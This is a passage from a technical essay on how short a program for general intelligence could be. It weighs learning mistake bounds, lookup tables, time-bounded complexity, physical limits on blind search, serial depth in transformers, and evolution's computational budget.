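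Taking a vote greatly reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and one is right. A predictor that follows the first hypothesis that still fits may make 999,999 mistakes, while one that follows the majority of those that still fit makes at most 19, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. For an endless list, the predictor can give the hypotheses different weights. *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* (Freivalds, Barzdins and Podnieks, 1991) shows that such a vote makes only slightly more than log₂ n mistakes if the right hypothesis is the n-th on the list. With 10^30 hypotheses ahead of the right one, that is a little over 100 mistakes.

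Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give a similar comparison for hypotheses that assign probabilities. A learner that averages over all the hypotheses by weight has an error bound like the one for Solomonoff induction. If the learner follows only the hypothesis with the highest weight, the bound is exponentially larger, and in some cases the error is that large.

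Voting takes little extra code, so a short program can also learn from few mistakes, but again it takes longer to run. Freivalds and his coauthors report that a predictor that makes close to the fewest possible mistakes may need time doubly exponential in the amount of data, or roughly 2^(2^(cm)) steps after m values, for some constant c. They don't show that every useful set of hypotheses requires this much time.

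Legg recognised that his definition of learning left out speed. He noted that limiting the time needed to generate the sequence, without limiting the predictor's resources, makes learning in the limit trivial. He suggested restricting both, and also asking how quickly the predictor learns, but expected this to be much harder to analyse.

### A short program that grows as it learns

Legg's theorem is about the length of a predictor before it has seen any data, while Wyeth considers how the program changes afterwards. He thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". He compares this to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Their training algorithm is fairly simple, but it produces a highly complicated model, which then learns from the text in a prompt. Wyeth calls his argument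 intuitive speculation. He cites Legg's theorem, the fact that fully compressed data look random, and Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program.

The theorem supports part of this. A predictor p that has read some data d is in effect a new predictor, whose complexity can be as high as K(p) + K(d) plus a constant. It may therefore be able to learn sequences that p couldn't learn from scratch. But a program with enough time doesn't have to become complex in this way. The time-limited predictor stores only the data and recomputes everything else for each guess. A program on a real computer doesn't have time to do that, so it has to store what it learns. Wyeth's description therefore fits physical computers much better than computers of unlimited size.

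One commenter on the essay argues that the source code has to be a learning algorithm, because it can't realistically list facts such as "tires are usually black". Such an algorithm could be simple and readable, but the commenter points out that people regard GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as inscrutable even though its learning algorithm was also simple and readable.

Another reply is that programs could keep a more transparent structure as they learn, but that even a simple system can behave unpredictably. Wyeth doubts that starting from a short algorithm makes a system any safer once it has modified itself beyond recognition. He thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could still help, because designers could then choose more wisely what the system optimises.

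## How program length trades against running time

A program can save time by storing results instead of recomputing them, but storing them makes the program longer. Salamon's k(x, y) quantifies this tradeoff for a fixed level of intelligence x. The program has to contain most of its answers when y, the number of steps allowed, is small, but it can search for them when y is enormous.

### Storing every answer

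In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that passes an hour of this test by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin like the present one, picks one at random and types its next sentence. A version that needs less storage arranges the conversations as a tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might type.

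Suppose the judge types 1,000 characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27^1000 possible inputs, or about 2 × 10^1431. A program that stores a reply to each input is over 10^1431 bits long, even if each reply is a single bit. Yet it finds its reply in about 1,000 steps, by following one branch of a tree for each character.

Nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, but a table limited to sensible conversations would also be too large to store. Block considered an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, guessed that 10^15 of them are meaningful, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, used an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible texts of 1,000 characters. He put the storage capacity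 of the universe at 10^120 bits, and found that even with 10^200 bits, a table would run out of room after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech.

Block argued that sensible replies don't prove intelligence, since this machine would give them and yet "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument needed the machine only to be logically possible. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses the table to show that a program that passes the test exists, because any conversation people could have is finite (he allows 10^20 bits) and a finite table can cover it. Anyone who thinks that computers can't pass must therefore argue that every such program needs an impossible amount of time, memory or program text. Aaronson saw little hope of proving that, and today's chatbots are strong evidence against it, since they hold long conversations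 with far smaller programs.

The table is 10^1431 bits long when written out, but its Kolmogorov complexity may be tiny by comparison. If a million-bit program can reply sensibly, a slightly longer program can run it on every possible input and fill in the table. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that thinking beings mustn't create the table by acting out the replies, so a computation of this kind would have to do it. The longer program is still short, and it replies quickly once the table is filled. The trade-off between length and time would disappear if y covered only the replies, so y has to include the set-up.

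Block also imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the body. The program is long because it must specify every particle's starting position and velocity. But its length is the same for an hour of conversation as for a decade, whereas the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The simulation takes far more steps than the table to produce each reply.

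### Measures that count both length and time

The closest standard measure to k is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string x within t steps. As t grows, this length falls in jumps until it reaches K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x with no time limit.

Levin's measure, Kt, has no time limit but adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that print x,

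where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose that only three programs print a certain string of a million bits.

| Program | Length | Steps | Length + log₂ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a stored copy | 1,000,000 bits | 10^6 | 1,000,020 |
| Unpacks a compressed copy | 20,000 bits | 10^9 | 20,030 |
| Calculates the string from a short rule | 500 bits | 10^30 | 600 |

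With a limit of a billion steps, the string's time-bounded complexity is 20,000 bits. Without a limit, it is 500 bits. Kt is 600.

The logarithm comes from Levin search, which takes about 2^ℓ · T steps to find a program of ℓ bits that runs for T steps. This equals 2^(ℓ + log₂ T), so an object with a Kt of 600 takes about 2^600 steps to find. Kt is a good measure of how hard something is to find by blind search, but a poor measure of whether anyone could run it. A running time of 2^100 years at a billion steps a second adds only 155 bits to Kt, the same as four or five lines of tightly encoded code.

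The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a third measure, logical depth, which is the running time of the shortest program. The string in the table has a depth of 10^30 steps. Bennett's full definition also considers programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that saving a bit or two can't change the depth enormously. A million coin tosses are shallow, because their shortest program prints a stored copy. A million zeros are shallow too. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to produce it, as the weights of a self-taught chess engine probably do.

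In these terms, an efficient general intelligence can be very deep and still fit the claim about short programs, as long as its complexity is low. Blind search is slow in both cases. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) restates the bound for Levin search in terms of depth: learning the process behind some data takes at most 2^(K + 1) times the depth of that process, where K is its complexity.

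### Problems with no fastest program

Extra length doesn't always save time, as the short, fast rule for Nim shows. By contrast, some problems have no fastest program, according to the speed-up theorem that Wyeth cited, which the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any program that solves such a problem, another is faster by any chosen margin on all but a finite number of inputs.

The proof constructs such a problem. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a function f one input at a time:

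1. On input n, give program i a time allowance that depends on n − i. The allowances are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each being 2 to the power of the one before.
2. Among programs 1 to n − 1, find the first that answers within its allowance, skipping any that step 3 has already struck off.
3. Make f(n) different from that program's answer, and strike the program off. If step 2 found nothing, f(n) is 0.

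If a program keeps finishing within its allowance, step 3 eventually strikes it off, so the program gets f wrong on at least one input. Every program that calculates f correctly therefore exceeds its allowance on all but a finite number of inputs.

The obvious way to calculate f spends most of its time on program 1, which has the largest allowance. But step 3 strikes off each program at most once, so after some input v it never strikes off any of the first 100 programs again. A program that stores the results up to v can ignore those 100 for later inputs. Ignoring each one removes one exponential from the running time, for example reducing it from 2^65,536 steps to 65,536.

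Ignoring the first 1,000 programs saves even more time but may require a longer table. The tables have to keep growing, because an endless series of ever faster programs can't fit among the finitely many programs below any given length. No general method can calculate v or the number h in Legg's predictor.

This is consistent with Hutter's short algorithm for well-defined problems, which on large inputs takes at most about five times as long as any program with a suitable proof. Beyond some point, the programs in Blum's series must lack such proofs, because otherwise Hutter's algorithm would keep up with them.

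The function f was constructed only so that fast programs would fail to compute it, and nobody has shown that intelligence resembles it. The theorem also applies only to functions with infinitely many inputs, so for conversations of limited length, the series of faster programs ends with Block's table.

### What a learner with limited time has to store

Limited time can also force a learner to use a longer program than the one that produced its data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can find. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data within T steps. They choose the one with the smallest value of

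ℓ(P) + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term, the length of the chosen program, is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that still look random to a learner with this time limit. Allowing more time never increases the sum of the two terms.

Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity and entropy for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule. The researchers trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, so the data had little epiplexity and little entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random. On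 rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they used more computation, and the epiplexity was high.

Each of the three rules takes eight bits to write down, and a learner with enough time could run them. For rule 54, the language models instead had to build a much longer description of the patterns the rule produces. Finzi and colleagues see the same effect in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, which builds megabytes of weights from simple rules.

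Unlike Kt and time-bounded complexity, epiplexity also depends on what a learner can discover. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. The generator and key together make a short, fast program for the output, so its Kt and time-bounded complexity are both low. But a learner without the key can't find that program in a reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a strong enough generator, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

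*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, points out that epiplexity can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. A learner that knew rule 54 and had time to run it for 48 steps would have almost nothing left to learn, but knowing the rule would be far less useful to a learner without time to run it.

The measured values are rough. The simpler of the two methods, which estimates epiplexity from how far and how slowly a network's error falls during training, typically gives a value several times that of the stricter method. The theory so far guarantees much less structure than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues proved that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is only about 30 for a billion bits. Their proof assumes that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

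More computation often raises epiplexity, since a learner with more time can find more patterns. This is consistent with k(x, y) never rising as y grows, because k is defined for a fixed level of performance, whereas the learner's predictions improve with more computation.

### How far blind search could get

A short program that tries all other programs is at the opposite end of the curve from Block's table. A generous estimate of how far it could get on a physical computer allows one step for each program it tries. There are at most 2^n valid programs of up to n bits, so N steps are enough to try every program of up to log₂ N bits. A computer that carries out 10^18 steps a second completes 10^27 steps in 32 years, which covers programs of up to about 90 bits.

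Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc² would be about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Over a year, that is 1.7 × 10^58 operations, enough for programs of up to 193 bits. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs more slowly.

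The true limit may be lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation, which would reduce the 193 bits to 183 and 163 respectively.

The limit of 10^120 operations for the observable universe that Hibbard used comes from Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*. The same calculation allows 10^90 bits of memory, or 10^120 bits if gravity can store information too. One of Lloyd's formulas uses the density of matter and gives about 2 × 10^119 operations. The other squares the ratio of the universe's age to the Planck time (5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds) and gives about 3 × 10^121. Lloyd deliberately ignores factors of this size, and they barely change the limit for blind search, which is 398 bits at 10^120 operations and between 396 and 403 bits across that range. Özkural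 reached almost the same figure, 397.6 bits, from the bound for Levin search.

A program can't do anything useful in one step, so the table also gives the limits for longer tests. The computer in the first row would need about 12 days to carry out 10^24 steps.

| Computer | Total steps | Limit at 1 step per program | Limit at 10^9 steps | Limit at 10^24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 steps a second for 32 years | 10^27 | 89 bits | 59 bits | 9 bits |
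| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 bits | 163 bits | 113 bits |
| The observable universe so far | 10^120 | 398 bits | 368 bits | 318 bits |

Real programs show how little fits within these limits. Tromp turned his 210-bit interpreter into a complete universal machine of 236 bits, and *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a later version of 232 bits. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer couldn't find either by blind search in a year. At a million steps per candidate, it would reach 173 bits, just enough to include a 167-bit program that lists the prime numbers. The universe could search past the 232-bit machine, but at one step per candidate it would have only 166 bits left for the rest of the program.

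Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words had 200 lines. Block uses it to show how easily people mistake a simple program for an intelligent one. A program of that length takes about 7,000 bits at the density of Tromp's code, or 20,000 bits after ordinary compression. Trying every program of up to 7,000 bits takes about 10^2107 steps, which is 10^1987 times Lloyd's limit for the whole universe. A computer a thousand times faster could search programs only 10 bits longer in the same time.

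These limits apply only to a search without hints. Suppose that a 400-bit program consists of ten 40-bit parts, and that the search can test each part separately. It then has to try about 10^13 candidates, compared with 10^120 if it looked for the whole program at once. Özkural takes the 400-bit limit to show how important this kind of step-by-step learning is. Evolution also builds on partial successes. But the intermediate tests add to the program's length unless the environment supplies them.

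A search can also exploit the structure of a problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, out of about 10^386,500 possible routes, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The essay calls computable versions of AIXI "galactic algorithms", which have excellent guarantees for enormous inputs but are far too slow to use on any real one.

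Finding an agent can also take far more computation than running it. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist even if finding it took exponential resources. The failure of blind search therefore doesn't show that efficient agents must be long, or that people couldn't write one by understanding the problem.

Blind search supports the claim that a very short program is enough if computation is finite but has no upper limit, as AIXItl shows. On a physically possible computer, it supports the claim only if some competent agent has a Kt below about 400 bits. That many bits can hold about 11 lines of tightly encoded code, and fewer after subtracting the share for running time. The smallest universal machine mentioned above would take up more than half of the 400 bits.

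## How the kind of computer changes the length needed

The limits on blind search are measured in a computer's total operations. Two computers with the same total can differ in what they can finish, because some operations have to wait for the results of others. A thousand processors can test a thousand programs at once, but they can't run one program a thousand times faster unless its steps can run at the same time. Width is the number of operations that can run at the same time, and serial depth is the number of steps that must run one after another. In Salamon's k(x, y), y is a single allowance of steps that doesn't distinguish width from serial depth.

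### Wide and deep programs

Running every program of up to l bits for t steps is about 2^l wide and only t deep, because no program depends on another's results. Choosing the winner adds little depth, because the computer can compare scores in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs, and so on, for about l rounds.

Full planning is wide too. An agent with two possible actions and two possible percepts has four continuations in each cycle, so there are 4^m futures over m cycles, and a separate processor can follow each one. But each processor has to work through its future one cycle at a time.

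Simulated evolution must run its generations one after another, because a generation can't start until its parents have been selected from the previous one. The members of a single generation can all be simulated at the same time. Gradient training, which adjusts a neural network's weights in many small updates, must also run its updates in order, because each update starts from the weights left by the last. The examples within an update can be processed in parallel.

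Suppose two machines each perform 10^40 operations. The wide machine has 10^30 processors that take 10^10 steps each, and the deep machine has 1,000 processors that take 10^37 steps each. In the table below, one cycle of the environment and one simulated lifetime each take a million steps. The planner works out every future from the beginning. A training update takes 10^20 operations, arranged in 1,000 serial steps.

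| Short program | Wide machine | Deep machine |
|---|---|---|
| Try every program of up to l bits | l = 99 at 10^10 steps each | l = 99 at 10^10 steps each, 66 at 10^20 or 33 at 10^30 |
| Plan over every possible future | 53 cycles ahead | 53 cycles ahead |
| Follow a single plan | 10,000 cycles | 10^31 cycles |
| Simulate evolution | 10^4 generations of 10^30 individuals | the same, or 10^21 generations of 10^13 individuals |
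| Train one network | 10^7 updates | 10^20 updates |

Given enough memory, the deep machine can finish everything that the wide one can. One processor can simulate many by carrying out a step for each in turn, so the deep machine's 1,000 processors need 10^27 turns to simulate one step of the wide machine's 10^30 processors, and 10^37 turns to simulate all 10^10 steps. The wide machine can't always finish what the deep one can, because it runs for only 10^10 steps. It could train 10^13 different networks at once, but none of them for more than 10 million updates.

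Too little depth can make the necessary program much longer. Suppose a program of a few thousand bits produces a competent agent after a billion updates. The deep machine has enough steps to run every update, but the wide machine has only enough for 1% of them, so its program would have to include the weights saved after the first 99%, which could take billions of bits.

On a physical computer, enormous computing power has to come mostly from width, because width is far easier to build than depth. To finish in a year, the wide machine needs only about 300 steps a second, though if each processor weighed a gram, the whole machine would have half the mass of Jupiter. To finish in the same time, the deep machine would have to complete each step in about 3 × 10^(−30) seconds, in which light crosses less than a millionth of the width of a proton.

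### Problems that may be inherently serial

A cleverer program can sometimes turn depth (steps done in sequence) into width (steps done at the same time). Multiplying a million numbers one after another takes 999,999 steps. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) describes a parallel method that takes only 20 rounds. Each round multiplies the remaining numbers in pairs, all at the same time, until one number is left.

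Complexity theorists use two classes of problem to study how often this works. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. How the processors share memory hardly matters, because the usual ways of sharing it differ by at most polylogarithmic factors in time and polynomial factors in the number of processors (*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core*, 2026).

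Every problem in NC is also in P, but the circuit value problem, which is in P, seems to lie outside NC. The problem is to find the output of a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its input of 0s and 1s. The obvious method evaluates each gate after the gates that feed it, so a long chain of gates takes a long time however many processors are available. A circuit can represent any run of a computer, with each layer of gates computing one step from the previous one, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give one for every problem in P. Problems in P with this property are called P-complete.

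Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, give the example of Rule 110, a cellular automaton like those that Finzi and colleagues used. Its rule takes only eight bits to write down, but predicting a cell many rows ahead is P-complete. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems in which they prove that acting even approximately optimally is inherently serial, assuming that some problems in P are inherently serial. A wide computer could guess a whole future at random and check all its steps at once, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the length of the future.

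Most researchers believe that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the more famous question of P and NP is hard because a proof that they differ would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. A proof that P differs from NC would likewise have to rule out every fast parallel algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

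Some problems that look serial can be solved quickly in parallel. One example is deciding whether every worker can have a different job, given an equal number of workers and jobs and a list of who can do what. The textbook methods improve a partial assignment one pair at a time, and each improvement depends on the earlier ones. But Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bipartite Matching is in NC* that a fast parallel method exists.

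Researchers had long known a version that uses random numbers. It makes a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and puts a random number wherever the worker can do the job and 0 everywhere else. It then calculates the table's determinant, which can be done quickly in parallel. The determinant is zero if no complete assignment exists and almost certainly nonzero if one does. The new method replaces the random numbers with fixed blocks of numbers.

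### The depth of transformers

A transformer processes all its input tokens (words or parts of words) at once, through a fixed number of layers. A 100-layer network therefore has about the same serial depth for a question of ten words as for one of 100,000. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers, fixed precision and polynomial width can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve using ordinary gates and gates that take a majority vote.

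Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks are "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general. This conclusion depends on the assumption that such problems exist in P, which theorists are a long way from proving. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) points out that no one has even shown that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve anything outside TC⁰.

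Liu and colleagues hypothesize that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, progress requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. A shallow network can make up for missing depth with size, but it may need exponentially many weights, much as Block's table needs an entry for every conversation. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned to control a simulated humanoid, and one with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096. By a rough count of the connections between layers, the deeper network had only about a hundredth as many weights.

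Extra depth adds time, even when the depth grows slowly. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) compares depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length to depth that grows with the square of that logarithm. For inputs of about 64,000 to a million tokens, the second takes 16 to 20 times as long.

A language model can gain depth without more weights by writing out its reasoning. It produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its answer can depend on up to a million layers of calculation. Liu and colleagues report evidence that models benefit from this extra depth. On four sets of maths problems, long chains of reasoning beat a majority vote over shorter ones that used the same number of tokens. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the gains from voting levelled off, while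 longer reasoning kept helping until it reached the limit on how much text the model could take in.

Running steps in sequence doesn't always add useful depth, though. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is limited to TC⁰, so is the whole process, even with infinitely many rounds. This is roughly because the output approaches a limit, and a fixed number of rounds gets close enough to it. In practice, image quality levels off at about 300 rounds. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an output whose underlying complexity doesn't grow with the problem.

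None of this establishes a minimum depth for general intelligence. P-completeness concerns the hardest cases of problems whose size can grow without limit, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, or approximate the answers well enough. They class answering maths questions as inherently serial because each solution is a chain of calculations that depend on earlier ones, but the chain in a school problem is short.

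Judging by the brain, acting may take far fewer serial steps than learning. If a neuron fires about 100 times a second and each firing counts as one step, a person who recognises a face in half a second uses about 50 serial steps. Thirty years of learning at the same rate would take about 10^11 steps, ten times as many as the wide machine has. Part of that learning might run in parallel, but nobody knows how much.

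### Memory

A program that runs for 10^10 steps can fill at most about 10^10 bits of memory, if each step writes one bit. When the deep machine tests such programs, each of its 1,000 processors can erase one candidate's work before starting the next, so the machine needs about 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, plus room for the best program so far. The wide machine tests 10^30 candidates at once, so it may need 10^40 bits.

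The search code also affects how much memory a search needs. The dovetailer stores the state of every unfinished program, so its memory use keeps growing. Levin's phased search restarts each candidate in every phase, which roughly doubles the work but lets the search reuse the same memory.

Evolution and gradient training can't discard intermediate results so freely. A population of 10^13 individuals with a million bits each takes up 10^19 bits, and the next generation depends on them. A network has to keep its weights throughout training.

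A program can be short enough and have all the time it needs, but still fail for lack of memory. A forum post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, compares the memory needed for a learning program's code with the memory needed for what it learns. Its author guesses that 64 KiB of machine code, about half a million bits, would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer, along with a simple simulation of classical physics. That is the entire memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. But an uncompressed list of 10,000 English words takes up about 76,000 bytes, more than that computer can hold. LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion weights, would fill the memory of 23 graphics cards.

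In theory, a computer can avoid using most of this memory by running for longer. The computer scientist Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that a standard theoretical machine can reproduce any computation of t steps using slightly more than √t cells of memory. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) restates the method, which turns the computation into a tree of smaller calculations and recalculates their results when needed instead of storing them all. A training run of 10^20 steps would need roughly 10^11 cells. However, the recalculation can take exponentially longer than the original run, so the result matters for computation that is finite but arbitrarily large, and not for physical computers.

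### Random bits

Cole Wyeth's essay *Paradigms for computation* (2025) describes a randomised algorithm as a finite program plus an infinite sequence of coin tosses. The algorithm typically uses more tosses on larger inputs, so its full description in effect grows as it runs. A short program might therefore seem able to make up for its missing length with coin tosses.

Random bits don't help produce a specific text, because writing a particular program by tossing coins takes about as many attempts as finding it by blind search. They help when most of the possible sequences would work, as with the random numbers in the matching method. In such cases, a short formula that produces random-looking numbers usually works just as well and adds very little to the program's length.

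The question of whether P equals BPP is roughly whether any program that uses coin tosses can be replaced by one that doesn't and isn't much slower. BPP is the class of problems that randomised programs can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the corresponding statement for programs with very little memory, L = BPL. In his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson lists this among the most important of that month's results, but notes that P = BPP was missing from the list. Wyeth weakly suspects that P and BPP differ, though he wouldn't bet on it.

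Without a limit on time, a program can replace coin tosses by trying every possible sequence of them and counting how often each answer comes up. This doesn't take much memory. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) proves that slightly fewer than t memory cells are enough to reproduce a randomised computation of t steps. For problems with a definite answer, coin tosses can therefore save only the few lines of code that go through all the sequences.

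### Libraries and hardware

Built-in operations shorten a program on any kind of computer. Consider a simple learner that predicts each number in a list `y` as a weighted sum of the inputs in a table `X`, and improves the weights `w` by gradient training. With the numerical library NumPy, the training loop takes two lines:

```
for _ in range(steps):
    w -= rate * X.T @ (X @ w - y) / len(y)
```

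Plain Python has no built-in operation for multiplying tables of numbers, so the program has to spell it out:

```
for _ in range(steps):
    e = [sum(a * b for a, b in zip(row, w)) - t for row, t in zip(X, y)]
    w = [b - rate * sum(d * row[j] for d, row in zip(e, X)) / len(y)
         for j, b in enumerate(w)]
```

Without indentation, the NumPy loop has 60 characters, or 480 bits, and the plain Python version has about 180 characters, or 1,440 bits. In machine code for a simple processor that can multiply and add fractional numbers, the loop needs roughly 40 instructions, or about 1,300 bits at 32 bits each. The machine code runs directly on the processor, but both Python versions also need an interpreter that takes up megabytes, and the NumPy library adds megabytes more.

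Only the library operations that the learner uses need to count toward the program's length, each in its shortest working form. NumPy's code for multiplying matrices is long because it has to be fast on many kinds of chip, but three nested loops do the same job slowly. The library therefore adds perhaps a thousand bits to the learner if computing power is unlimited, and far more if the program has to run quickly on a real computer.

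The machine code in turn relies on the processor's circuits for multiplication. The method for comparing reference machines can also measure these circuits, by the length of the shortest program that makes a simple machine imitate the processor. A modern chip has billions of transistors, but a slow imitation doesn't need to describe each one separately, because many provide memory, repeat the same unit or exist only for speed. An emulator for a simple processor takes a few hundred lines, or about 10,000 bits at the density of Tromp's code. That is several times the length of this learner, so counting the hardware can affect the length more than choosing between Python and machine code.

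*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* notes that a processor with a whole language model built into its circuitry could probably do a lot with a 64 KiB program, but counting the hardware toward the program's length would cancel the saving.

Wyeth makes the related point that there is no hard division between an algorithm and its input. A very short program can read the beginning of its input as the description of a complicated learner and then run that learner.

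Wyeth also thinks that a large language model is more like a massive circuit than a Turing machine. A circuit handles inputs of one fixed size. For any one size, every problem, even the halting problem, has a circuit that solves it, because the circuit can contain a table of all the answers. The definition of NC in *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) excludes such tables by requiring the circuits to be "uniform", meaning that one program can generate the circuits for every size. Uniform circuits can be enormously wide and still have a short description, namely the program that generates them.

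A commenter on Wyeth's essay complains that neither Turing machines nor lambda calculus map well onto today's computers, and that there is no good theoretical model for graphics processors. This makes little difference to program length, because the invariance theorem implies that moving from a parallel reference machine to a serial one adds at most the length of an interpreter. The theorem does not limit the increase in running time, and a serial machine that simulates 10^30 processors may need 10^30 times as many steps.

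## Evidence from evolution and the genome

Natural selection produced human intelligence, and this fact supports two separate arguments that a program for general intelligence could be short. The first is that variation and selection take very little text to describe, so a large enough simulation of them could produce intelligence again. The second is that a person grows from a genome of known length, so the inherited instructions for an intelligent being can't be longer than that. The first argument suggests a much shorter program than the second, but one that needs far more computation.

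### Evolution as a short program

The core of an evolutionary search fits in a few lines:

```
population = random_creatures(N)
while True:
    scores = [fitness(c) for c in population]
    parents = select(population, scores)
    population = [mutate(choice(parents)) for i in range(N)]
```

Each generation is made up of slightly altered copies of the most successful members of the previous one. Like Yudkowsky's program that simulates 10^44 organisms, this program could produce something that looks far more complex than itself. But `random_creatures` needs a format for describing a creature, and `fitness` needs a world for the creature to live in. Those two functions could easily be longer than the rest of the program.

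An evolutionary search can go much further than a blind one because it keeps partial successes. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A blind search that tried 10^40 programs would cover only programs up to 132 bits long, while the human genome has billions of bits.

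The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that if evolution, a blind process, could produce intelligence, engineers probably can too. That may be right, but engineers could succeed by methods unrelated to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this argument from a narrower one, that evolutionary search on a fast enough computer would give results like nature's. Only the narrower argument is relevant to the five-line loop, and it depends on how fast the computer would have to be.

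### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because testing a creature's intelligence probably means simulating its brain. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and very abstract models take 100 to 1,000 times fewer. An electrically realistic model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that.

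They then estimate that simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be about 10^34, since even one operation per neuron per simulated second gives 10^25 × 10^9. With that correction, the total for the year is between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 operations.

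Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total directly. She used several biological quantities as reference points for how much computation it might take to train a very capable AI system, and the largest was the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, or roughly 10^16 seconds. As a typical ancestor she took a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10^4 operations per second, and she assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any one time. The total is

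10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations.

Humans now add about 7 × 10^24 operations per second, nearly as many as all nematodes, but humans did not exist for almost all of this period.

Cotra's total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. Both estimates project the number of small animals alive today back over hundreds of millions of years, so their agreement is limited support for either one. A computer that carried out 10^18 operations per second would need about 3 × 10^15 years to perform 10^41 operations, while Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need less than a nanosecond.

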